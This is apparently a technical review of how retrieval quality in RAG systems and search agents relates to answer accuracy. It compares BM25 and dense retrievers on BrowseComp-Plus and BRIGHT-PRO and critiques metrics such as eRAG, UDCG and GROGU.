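Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) compared BM25 with the dense retriever e5 on Natural Questions in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*. With 40 passages, recall was 0.73 for BM25 and 0.90 for e5. They gave four reader models, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, increasing numbers of passages. With BM25, accuracy generally kept rising or slipped slightly, whereas with e5 it rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply.

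With Gemma 2 9B as the reader, accuracy fell more with e5 than with BM25 as the context grew, even though e5 had the higher precision. Precision therefore doesn't explain the difference between the retrievers. Recall doesn't explain the fall in accuracy either, because adding passages can't lower recall.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the wrong passages. Three readers received one passage with the answer and a varying number without it, which were either retrieved by e5, Contriever or BM25 or sampled at random. Accuracy generally fell as more wrong passages were added, and it fell further when they came from a stronger retriever. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but still lost accuracy with retrieved ones.

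The likely reason is that the wrong passages a retriever ranks highest are the ones that most resemble evidence under its scoring method. If someone asks when a bridge opened, BM25 may return a traffic report that repeats the bridge's name. A dense retriever may return a passage that gives the opening date of a neighbouring bridge, which is much more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

These results concern how accuracy changes as passages are added, and they suggest that the best number of passages depends on the retriever. They don't show that e5 leads to worse answers than BM25 at a given context size, since accuracy with e5 can fall further and still be higher. The reader models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less accuracy to distractors.

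Jin and colleagues also tried placing the highest-ranked passages at both ends of the prompt. This raised accuracy when there were many passages but made almost no difference when there were few, which fits Cuconasu and colleagues' results with five passages.

### Changing the retriever and keeping the reader

When retrievers differ widely in quality, retrieval scores and answer scores tend to rank them similarly, as they did for Ban and colleagues' 25 systems. *KITE*'s memory test kept the reader and the number of retrieved tokens the same, and the paper's own method, plan-guided retrieval, had the highest recall and accuracy on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S. On LoCoMo, accuracy was consistently higher than recall because the labels often include more turns than the answer requires.

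The rankings agree less well when the retrievers are close. *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering* (2025) tested five embedding models on questions about a mathematics textbook, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. The model voyage-3-large had higher retrieval accuracy than nv-embed-v2, but with one retrieved page the reader's F1 was 0.523 with voyage and 0.537 with nv-embed. The best retriever by F1 also changed with the number of pages:

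| Retriever | 1 page | 3 pages | 5 pages | 10 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 0.523 | 0.543 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| nv-embed-v2 | 0.537 | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.539 |
| OpenAI embedding-3-large | 0.531 | 0.549 | 0.533 | 0.543 |
| gte-large | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.514 | 0.534 | 0.541 | 0.535 |

Differences this small and unstable could easily be noise. The paper's explanation is that near misses still give the reader useful context, since F1 without retrieval was only 0.475. This is plausible for a textbook, where the page next to the right one often covers the same method. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a near miss was more likely to concern a different fact. The harm from a miss therefore seems to depend on the collection as well as the retriever.

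*One Size Does Not Fit All!* (2026) tested combinations of increasingly complex retrievers and readers on four question sets. Stronger retrieval generally improved the answers, but the second-highest retrieval setting sometimes beat the highest. Retrievers with equal recall can also lead to different answer scores, as BM25 and the hybrid did on Huang and colleagues' temporal questions, though that difference could be due to chance.

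Retrievers with equal recall may also succeed on different questions. Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, compared 13 retrievers on questions that require information from several documents. Those that search a graph of linked entities retrieved largely the same information, while BM25 found information that the others missed. A well-chosen combination could beat any single retriever. BM25 may therefore be worth adding to a system even if it has lower recall than the existing retriever.

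### Agents that can search again

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and can search again before answering. Unlike a system that searches once, it can recover from a miss by rewording the query or looking for a different clue. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) tested this on 100 LoCoMo questions, with the same memory and the same reader, GPT-5.6 Luna, throughout. Repeated searches of the organised memory led to correct answers that a single word-matching or dense search had missed.

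With several searches, recall can refer to the results of one search or to everything the agent retrieved. If an agent makes $T$ searches and $R_k^{(t)}$ is the set of results from search $t$, then

$$\text{Whole-run recall}=\frac{\left|E\cap\left(R_k^{(1)}\cup\dots\cup R_k^{(T)}\right)\right|}{|E|}$$

Evaluators usually compute recall for a single search with the user's full question as the query, but an agent may never run that query. *ITER* (2026) reports recall over the agent's whole run and a stricter score that counts only the evidence documents the agent opened.

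### BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 difficult questions with short answers, which agents normally research on the live web. Search engines and web pages change over time, so it is hard to tell how much a result depends on the retriever. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. OpenAI's o3 found supporting pages, and 14 annotators spent over 400 hours checking and adding to them. The final benchmark has 830 questions with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, including about three gold documents, which contain the answer. The rest of the collection consists of misleading pages from web searches on parts of the questions.

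Each search returns the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table compares BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever, for eight agents:

| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Whole-run recall, BM25 | Whole-run recall, Qwen3 | Searches, BM25 | Searches, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
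| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 52.6% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 21.5% | 40.2% | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 21.3% | 47.3% | 10.0 | 9.0 |

The dense retriever improved every agent's accuracy and reduced the number of searches each agent made. But the recall of a single search would have been a poor guide to accuracy. With the full question as the query, BM25 finds only 1.2% of the evidence in its top five results, and Qwen3 finds 14.5%. GPT-5 with BM25 still found 61.7% of the evidence over about 23 searches and answered more than half the questions correctly.

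Qwen3 gave all eight agents the same 13-point advantage in single-search recall, but their gains in accuracy ranged from 9.6 to 22.4 points. Gains in whole-run recall explain most of that variation. Accuracy rose by 0.74 to 1.02 points for each extra point of whole-run recall.

Chen and colleagues also tested five retrievers with two weaker agents, Qwen3-32B and Search-R1. For both agents, the retrievers ranked in the same order by single-search recall as by answer accuracy. These agents made fewer than two searches per question on average, so they behaved much like ordinary RAG systems.

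The size of the dense retriever's advantage may depend on the collection. When the researchers expanded the collection to almost 9.8 million documents, the accuracy gap between the two retrievers shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1. The paper correctly concludes that the ranking of retrievers didn't change, but the smaller gap also matters to a developer choosing between them.

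### Is BM25 enough for a stronger agent?

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, argue that the earlier experiments used BM25 badly. Their agent, Pi-Serini, uses only BM25 and reached 74.6% on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5 and 83.1% with GPT-5.5. Here are the GPT-5 results beside those from the original benchmark, all graded by the same judge:

| System with GPT-5 | Retriever | Accuracy | Evidence shown to the agent |
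|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | BM25 | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Original agent | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Pi-Serini | Tuned BM25 | 74.6% | 62.7% |

The first two accuracies are two to three points higher than in the earlier table because Hsu and colleagues regraded the answers with a different model. With 830 questions, the difference between 73.0% and 74.6% could be due to chance.

Pi-Serini differs from the original agent in several other ways. Each search finds up to 1,000 documents and shows the agent the top five, and a second tool lets the agent browse further down the list. A third tool opens whole documents, whereas the original agent sees only their first 512 tokens. The prompt is new, and a time limit of 300 seconds per question replaces the limit on steps.

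The usual software defaults for BM25, $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, suit short passages, but these documents average over 5,000 words. Pi-Serini instead uses $k_1=25$ and $b=1$. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word then count 7.4 times as much as one, compared with 1.7 times under the defaults. This helps to separate a page about a person from a long page that mentions the person in passing. The higher $b$ also penalises long documents more.

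In a test on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, the new settings alone raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. This is strong evidence that poor settings had limited BM25's performance. But Hsu and colleagues chose the new settings using questions from the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

The experiments didn't test Pi-Serini with a dense retriever, so they show that an agent can do well with BM25, but not that the same agent wouldn't benefit from a dense retriever. Access to whole documents probably accounts for part of the improvement. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6% with the same dense retriever.

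Pi-Serini reports 94.7% "surfaced" recall with GPT-5.5, but this counts all of the up to 1,000 documents that each search finds, most of which the agent never sees. The agent saw 73.6% of the evidence. Across the nine models tested, the correlation between surfaced recall and accuracy is about zero. For recall of evidence shown to the agent, it is 0.45, though nine models are too few to establish even that correlation.

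### One-shot rankings against agent rankings

Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, changed only the retriever inside each of two agents. Their benchmark, BRIGHT-PRO, has 739 questions from Stack Exchange. Experts divided each question into the aspects a good answer should cover. The benchmark's main retrieval score is a version of NDCG that halves a passage's credit for each earlier passage on the same aspect.

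For the agent tests, they used a sample of 175 questions. Each search returned five passages, and GPT-5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. In one test the agent made a fixed number of searches, and in another it decided when to stop. These are the results with GPT-5-mini as the agent:

| Retriever | One-shot score | Score after the agent's first search | Answer quality, three searches | Answer quality, agent decides | Searches, agent decides |
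|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 68.0 | 56.7 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 5.1 |
| DIVER-4B-1020 | 63.7 | 44.3 | 4.16 | 4.43 | 5.6 |
| DIVER-4B | 59.9 | 46.8 | 4.29 | 4.46 | 5.9 |
| RTriever-4B | 55.3 | 44.2 | 4.25 | 4.43 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 44.1 | 4.10 | 4.49 | 6.3 |
| INSTRUCTOR-XL | 46.3 | 35.2 | 4.14 | 4.35 | 7.1 |
| GTE-7B | 45.5 | 45.9 | 4.23 | 4.51 | 6.7 |
| GritLM-7B | 44.1 | 40.3 | 4.07 | 4.47 | 7.0 |
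| ReasonIR-8B | 41.0 | 37.1 | 4.11 | 4.42 | 7.2 |
| BM25 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 4.12 | 4.42 | 5.7 |

BM25 ranks last of these ten retrievers in the one-shot ranking but fourth after the agent's first search. Zhao and colleagues attribute its rise to follow-up queries with concrete keywords. But most of the rise comes before any follow-up, so the agent's rewording of the original question probably matters more. The comparison is rough because the one-shot score covers all the questions and the top 25 results, while the first-search score covers only the sampled questions and the top five results.

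The rank correlation between the one-shot score and answer quality is 0.70 after three searches. When the agent decides when to stop, the correlation falls to 0.17, and the highest quality comes with GTE-7B, which ranks seventh on the one-shot score. Retrievers with higher one-shot scores still tend to need fewer searches, and the two rankings correlate at 0.95 when BM25 is excluded. The agent seems to compensate for a weaker retriever by searching more, so the choice of retriever mainly affects the number of searches. The quality grades are also all between 4.35 and 4.51, and a stricter judge might have found larger differences.

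The gap between BM25 and Qwen3 on BrowseComp-Plus remained even when agents could search without limit. BM25 had poor settings there, and each question requires one obscure fact, so an agent that never finds it gets no credit. On BRIGHT-PRO, however, an agent can write a reasonable explanation from partial evidence and its own knowledge.

The best retriever can also vary with the agent. With Qwen3.5-122B as the agent, RTriever-4B gave the highest answer quality (4.06), and BM25 (4.01) was slightly ahead of BGE-Reasoner (3.99). *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six retrievers with three agents on seven question sets. E5 beat REPLUG, a retriever trained on feedback from a reader, by 0.9 points with one agent, trailed it by 0.5 with another, and nearly tied it with the third.

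Two other retrievers trained to help a reader after a single search, LLM-Embedder and SCARLet, were often worse than plain E5 in these agents. Liu and colleagues trained their own retriever on agents' queries, favouring relevant passages after which the agent reached the right answer. All three agents had their highest average accuracy with this retriever. The agent trained alongside it also needed about 10% fewer searches than with REPLUG on HotpotQA and 15% fewer on TriviaQA.

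Sometimes the choice of retriever hardly matters because another part of the system does most of the selection. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), the agent writes logical conditions that determine which web pages are eligible, and a dense retriever only ranks the eligible pages. Accuracy ranged from 34.6% to 38.0% across six encoders for the retriever.

### Recall of one search and recall over a whole run

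In the available evidence, a search agent's accuracy is much more closely related to recall over the whole run than to the recall of a single search. The strongest evidence comes from *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026), which tested six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same tools and the same retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 74.1%, even though any single-search score of the retriever is the same for all six. Recall over the first 25 searches correlated with accuracy at 0.99.

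Agents that searched more were not more accurate. GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent, made a median of 14 searches per question, and gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate, made 33. Between 78% and 94% of searches returned no new evidence, and agents that hadn't found the answer tended to keep searching.

A correlation across six agents could mean only that stronger models are better at both retrieving and answering. So Liu and Zhu also compared agents on the same question, using the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they retrieved one and 2.2% when they didn't. In the earlier formula, this makes $a_1-a_0$ about 0.72, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o on LongMemEval. A reader model can rarely guess such obscure answers, so a correct answer almost always requires a gold document.

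This comparison holds the difficulty of the question constant, but not the agent's ability. A stronger agent may be better at both finding a document and reading it. An agent may also already suspect the answer and search for it by name, so that its knowledge helps it find the document. When Liu and Zhu controlled for recall, the stronger agents' advantage over gpt-oss-120b on the same questions shrank by 56–60%, which leaves a substantial part to be explained by other abilities.

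They conclude that agents fail to find evidence because of their queries, not the retriever, since recall varied so much with the retriever fixed. But an experiment with only one retriever can't rule out the retriever's influence. In Chen and colleagues' results, replacing BM25 with Qwen3 raised whole-run recall by 12 to 28 points for the same agent. A difference in whole-run recall can therefore come from either the agent or the retriever.

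Returning more results per search can also raise whole-run recall without clearly improving accuracy. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) increased the number of results per search from 5 to 20 for two agents that had received a misleading hint. Over 100 questions, recall of gold documents rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). The agents didn't open gold pages any more often. Accuracy would have risen by about 6 to 9 points if it had increased with recall at the same rate as when Chen and colleagues changed the retriever.

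A different search tool can even reverse the usual relation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, let GPT-5.4 nano search the files of BrowseComp-Plus directly with command-line tools, which find exact strings and display the text around them. On 100 questions, they compared this with two ordinary retrievers:

| Search tool | Found at least one gold document | Whole-run recall of gold documents | Accuracy |
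|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 63% | 42.8% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 74% | 56.7% | 45% |
| Command-line tools | 70% | 28.0% | 73% |

Direct search found half as many gold documents as the dense retriever but led to far more correct answers. One gold document is often enough, and the agent could search it for the exact passage it needed. With the full set of commands, the agent made about twice as many tool calls as with the dense retriever. When Li and colleagues limited it to text search and file reading, it made about as many calls as with the dense retriever and still reached 61% accuracy.

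Direct search becomes less effective in a large collection because exact strings match too many files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, accuracy fell by 13.6 points when the collection doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, and it fell to 37.5% at 400,000.

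## How well retrieval metrics predict answers, and metrics built from the reader's own responses

Liu and Zhu found a correlation of 0.99 between recall and accuracy using the averages of six agents. Studies that compare individual questions usually find much lower correlations, even when better retrieval clearly leads to better answers. To interpret a published correlation, one has to know whether it compares questions, contexts or whole systems.

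### Rank correlations and the level of comparison

Many of these studies use rank correlations, which depend only on how two scores order things. One is Kendall's tau, which compares the order of pairs. Spearman's rho instead compares ranks. For $n$ items without ties, with $d_i$ the difference between an item's two ranks,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If two scores rank five systems in the same order except for swapping the top two, tau is 0.8 and rho is 0.9. Pearson's $r$, the ordinary correlation, uses the values themselves and measures how close the points are to a straight line. When both scores can only be yes or no, all three are equal, provided tau includes the usual correction for ties.

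Suppose a reader answers 65% of questions correctly after retrieval succeeds ($a_1$) and 25% after it fails ($a_0$). Three retrievers with different success rates then give these results:

| Retrieval success, $h$ | Answer accuracy | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Across the three systems, success and accuracy lie exactly on a line, so the system-level correlation is 1. Across all the questions pooled together, it is only about 0.39, because the reader gets many questions wrong after a success and some right after a failure. The averages hide those exceptions. For one system with accuracy $A$, the question-level correlation is

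$$r=(a_1-a_0)\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{A(1-A)}}$$

GPT-4o's results with the best LongMemEval design give a correlation of 0.45, although recall ranked the round designs almost perfectly by accuracy. The correlation also depends on how often retrieval succeeds. In the example above, raising $h$ to 0.95 lowers the correlation to 0.18, even though each retrieval success improves the chance of a correct answer as much as before. Retrieval then fails too rarely to explain much of the difference between questions.

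A question-level correlation can also overstate how much retrieval affects answers. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The retriever succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the reader answers the same percentages correctly regardless of what the retriever finds. Retrieval has no effect on the answers, but the two scores still correlate at 0.38 across questions.

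*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) used 96 questions about a telecommunications company's internal documents, and two people graded the answers of a single system. Recall counted by the words of the evidence correlated with their grades at 0.35, and recall counted by whole documents at 0.05. With 96 questions, the 95% interval for the first figure is about 0.16 to 0.51. A commercial-style toolkit's "claim recall", in which a language model checks the retrieved text for the facts in the reference answer, correlated at close to 0.7. Brabant considers that too high for a measure of retrieval alone and suspects that it partly reflects how easy the question is. A metric that measured only difficulty would also correlate with the grades, but it couldn't be used to compare systems because it would give them all the same score.

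Comparing several contexts for the same question, or several systems on the same set of questions, removes this problem because question difficulty stays the same.

### eRAG: labels from the reader's answers

One way to make a retrieval score follow the answers more closely is to let the reader produce the relevance labels. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed this method under the name eRAG. The reader answers the question from each retrieved passage alone, and the score of that answer becomes the passage's label:

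$$G_q(d)=\mathcal{E}\big(M(q,\{d\}),\,y\big)$$

The label for passage $d$ is $\mathcal{E}(M(q,\{d\}), y)$, where $M(q,\{d\})$ is the reader's answer to question $q$ from that passage alone, $y$ is the reference answer, and $\mathcal{E}$ is an answer score such as exact match. The labels then go into an ordinary retrieval metric. Precision becomes the average label in the list, and any-evidence recall becomes the highest label.

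The main test used T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, as the reader. The researchers fine-tuned it for each task and gave it 50 passages. The table gives Kendall's tau between precision and the answer score across questions, with BM25 as the retriever. Searching for the answer's exact words doesn't work for FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true, or for Wizard of Wikipedia, which consists of conversations.

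| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the answer's words | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Benchmark's own labels | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B judges relevance | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| eRAG | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The benchmark's own labels predict answer accuracy very poorly. They mark whole Wikipedia pages, and the researchers counted every 100-word passage from a marked page as evidence, though many of those passages presumably don't contain the answer. Checking passages for the answer's words, without using the reader, at least doubles the correlation on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and nearly doubles it on TriviaQA. The low figures therefore reflect these crude labels as much as the limits of retrieval metrics.

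eRAG's own figures probably benefit from differences in difficulty. If T5-small can guess an answer, it will tend to get it right from each passage alone and from all 50 together, whether or not the passages help. The correlation was highest on HotpotQA, where a single passage often shouldn't be enough, so guessable questions may account for some of it. A comparison of different contexts for the same question would have been a stricter test.

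For every type of label, the correlation fell as the reader received more passages. Salemi and Zamani attribute this to the reader combining information from many passages, while the metrics judge each passage separately. On average, their method took less than half as long as running the full system and used much less memory, because reading passages one at a time takes less computation than reading them together.

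### Topical relevance and recall

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, used human labels for topical relevance. They measured how much the passages improved the answer over the one that the reader, Llama 3 8B, gave without any:

$$U=\frac{P_{\text{with passages}}-P_{\text{without}}}{P_{\text{without}}}$$

The answer score $P$ is the answer's highest BERTScore similarity to any passage labelled relevant. On two TREC collections, with 43 and 54 questions, NDCG had a small positive correlation with the gain in $P$, and the correlation shrank as the context grew to 15 passages. With so few questions, it is hard to tell a small correlation from a moderate one.

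Yet the average results leave little doubt that relevance helps. Contexts made up only of relevant passages improved the score by 10% to 17%, while contexts made up only of irrelevant ones changed it by −4% to +1%. On a larger set of 6,980 questions, reordering BM25's results with MonoT5, a stronger ranker, gave better answers at every context size:

| Passages in the context | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
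| Gain with BM25 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Gain with BM25 and MonoT5 | 9.2% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Gain with BM25 and MonoT5, order reversed | 8.5% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 6.1% |

MonoT5's advantage over BM25 falls from 5 points to 2, since a longer list from BM25 includes more of the passages MonoT5 would have put at the top. The last row conflicts with Cuconasu and colleagues' finding that reversing the order of five passages did no harm. The answer score may explain some of this conflict, because it rewards similarity to a relevant passage. A reader that tends to repeat the first passage would score well when the best one comes first, whether or not it answers the question better.

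Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, start from a practical difficulty. Recall requires knowing how much evidence exists, and in a changing collection nobody does. They compared NDCG with two other scores. Let $n$ be the number of evidence passages among the $k$ retrieved and $N$ the number that exist:

$$F=\frac{n}{\alpha k+(1-\alpha)N}\qquad\qquad T=(1-\alpha)\,n-\alpha\,\frac{k-n}{k}$$

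$F$ combines precision and recall, and equals precision when $\alpha$ is 1 and recall when $\alpha$ is 0. The paper's own metric, $T$, rewards the number of evidence passages found and subtracts the share of the context that isn't evidence. It needs labels only for the retrieved passages.

GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer from the retrieved passages and another from all the labelled evidence, then graded from 1 to 5 how much of the second answer's information appeared in the first. The best of the three scores for each combination of dataset, retriever and context size had a Spearman correlation with the grade of 0.22 to 0.60. With one retriever on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, the correlation was 0.57 when the context held fewer passages than the labelled evidence, and 0.30 when it held at least seven times as many. On Natural Questions, the same retriever's correlation fell from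 0.59 to 0.30. The formula for question-level correlation predicts this pattern when retrieval nearly always succeeds.

On a third dataset, made from scientific abstracts, the correlation didn't collapse in this way. Each "question" is the name of a research field, and every abstract from that field counts as evidence. Longer lists of results therefore still differ in how many relevant and unrelated abstracts they give the reader.

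$T$ usually came close to $F$, so a developer can use it to monitor retrieval without knowing the total amount of evidence. The comparison doesn't show whether recall matters more than precision, because Schwartz and colleagues grouped their data by $k/N$. Within each group, precision and recall are proportional and so rank the results identically. The researchers also chose the best of 702 values of $\alpha$ for each group, which helps $F$ and $T$ but not NDCG.

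NDCG was mostly worse than $F$, but the version tested builds the ideal ranking from the retrieved passages alone, which makes it a poor measure of how much evidence the reader gets. A list whose only evidence passage is ranked first scores 1, while a list with four evidence passages at ranks 2 to 5 scores 0.76.

### UDCG: rewarding evidence and penalising distractors

Trappolini and colleagues presented their alternative to NDCG at the EACL conference in March 2026. Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG) uses the reader's willingness to answer from each passage. The reader receives one passage $p$ with the instruction to refuse if the answer isn't there. The passage's utility is

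$$u(q,p)=R(q,p)\,\big(1-P(\text{refusal}\mid q,p)\big)$$

where $R$ is 1 if the passage is relevant and −1 if it isn't. A relevant passage that the reader can use has a utility near 1. An irrelevant passage that tempts the reader to answer has one near −1, and an irrelevant passage that it ignores has one near 0. For irrelevant passages, this is the distracting effect with a minus sign.

For a context of $k$ passages, let $B$ be the sum of the positive utilities and $H$ the sum of the negative ones without their minus signs. UDCG gives $H$ less weight and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

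$$\mathrm{UDCG}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{B-\gamma H}{k}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad \gamma=\tfrac13$$

Suppose the evidence passage has a utility of 0.9, each weak distractor has −0.1 and each hard distractor has −0.9. With four weak distractors, $B$ is 0.9 and $H$ is 0.4. A third of 0.4 is 0.133, so the value before $\sigma$ is (0.9 − 0.133)/5 = 0.153, and UDCG is 0.538. These are the scores for three contexts:

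| Context | Precision | Value before $\sigma$ | UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and four weak distractors | 0.2 | 0.153 | 0.538 |
| Evidence and four hard distractors | 0.2 | −0.060 | 0.485 |
| Five weak distractors | 0 | −0.033 | 0.492 |

UDCG separates the first two contexts, which standard metrics can't do. But with these values it ranks a context with no evidence above one that has the evidence among hard distractors. Readers still answer most questions correctly in the second case, so the penalty is too heavy here. Ranking the two contexts correctly would require $\gamma$ to be below 0.29. Scores can only range from 0.42 to 0.73, so they are useful for comparing contexts but mean little on their own.

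To test the metric, Trappolini and colleagues made ten contexts for each question by drawing five passages at random from the top 25 results. Half of the contexts had at least one relevant passage and half had none. They ranked contexts that led to correct answers first, those that led to refusals next, and those that led to wrong answers last. Then they calculated the Spearman correlation between this ranking and each metric's. The table gives averages over five datasets, calculated from the published results:

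| Reader | NDCG | Precision | eRAG | UDCG | UDCG with position weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama 8B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 70B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| All | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

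The paper reports an average improvement over NDCG of 36%, or 10 points, but 10 points on a base of 0.54 is only about 18%. Plain precision beats NDCG in all 30 combinations of reader and dataset, and a developer can get about a third of the improvement by just counting relevant passages. The paper also appears to define NDCG's ideal ranking from the retrieved list alone, which would put NDCG at the same disadvantage as in Schwartz and colleagues' study.

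The last column uses a version of UDCG that learns separate weights for evidence and distractors at each position. It hardly improves on the simple version, as one would expect from Cuconasu and colleagues' results on realistic contexts of five passages. In a breakdown for Natural Questions, the learned version averaged 0.54 with yes-or-no relevance. Using graded usefulness instead raised the average to 0.58, and also including distractors raised it to 0.61, so the two changes contributed about equally.

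Half the contexts contained no relevant passage, and the grading rules never count an answer from such a context as correct. Any metric that detects relevant passages can therefore correlate fairly well with answer accuracy in this test. The correlations would probably be lower in ordinary use, where a reader can answer correctly from what it learned in training.

A second experiment tested whether the utilities help to choose passages. For 1,000 questions per dataset, Trappolini and colleagues picked the best five of 25 passages according to each type of label. These are averages over the six readers:

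| Labels used to choose the passages | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no relevance, ties broken by the retriever | 74.3% | 13.0% | 12.7% |
| UDCG's utilities | 75.8% | 17.9% | 6.4% |
| eRAG | 63.7% | 21.5% | 14.7% |

The utilities add only 1.5 points of accuracy but halve the wrong answers, mainly by turning them into refusals. That reduction matters a great deal in fields such as medicine, but a benchmark that reports only accuracy doesn't show it. The selection relies on relevance labels that a model made using the reference answers, so a live system couldn't do the same directly.

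UDCG also needs the reader's output probabilities, to find out how likely a refusal is. Many commercial models return only text, so developers who use them can't compute the metric as defined.

### Why eRAG did well in one study and badly in the other

eRAG's correlation is around 0.5 in the original study and 0.18 in Trappolini and colleagues' study, but the two tests have little in common. The first compares different questions, so eRAG can benefit from differences in difficulty. The second compares contexts for the same question, where that advantage disappears.

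The T5-small reader was fine-tuned on each dataset and always tried to answer, while the newer readers were instructed to refuse when the passages lacked the answer. If the context has no relevant passage, a reader that answers correctly from memory gets full credit in the first study and none in the second.

How answers are scored probably matters too. For short answers, Salemi and Zamani labelled passages by exact match. Trappolini and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for words that appear in the same order as in the reference. Like token F1, ROUGE-L can give a high score to a date with the wrong year, so a distractor that leads to such an answer gets a high label, while a harmless passage that leads to a refusal gets zero. eRAG with this score can therefore rate hard distractors above harmless passages. In the selection experiment, it sometimes chose irrelevant passages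 over relevant ones, and only 71% to 77% of its contexts contained a relevant passage, although 87% could have.

The low result is a good reason to be wary of using eRAG with word-overlap scores, but the test was not a clean replication of the original. Rerunning it on the same ten contexts with a stricter answer judge would show how much of the drop comes from ROUGE-L.

### Metrics based on the reader's confidence

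Both eRAG and UDCG need reference answers or relevance labels. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (Hua, Castellucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes GROGU, a metric intended to work without either. GROGU is the reader's confidence in its answer with the documents minus its confidence without them. Confidence is low when entropy is high, meaning that the reader spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Since phrases like "the answer is" are predictable with any document, the metric counts mainly the tokens whose entropy changes noticeably when the documents are present.

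On Natural Questions, GROGU scored the labelled evidence above the retriever's highest-ranked distractor for 78% of questions with Phi-4 as the reader and 82% with Qwen 2.5 7B. In a harder test, each reader received the evidence with either four random passages or four retrieved passages that were likely to be distracting. Accuracy for Phi-4 was 91.4% with the random passages and 87.0% with the retrieved ones, and for Qwen it was 88.2% and 80.3%.

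Hua and colleagues then took only the questions where one context led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, and checked which context each score favoured:

| Score | Phi-4, 244 questions | Qwen, 414 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's relevance score | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| GROGU | 66.0% | 68.8% |
| Always choosing the random passages | 76.2% | 77.5% |

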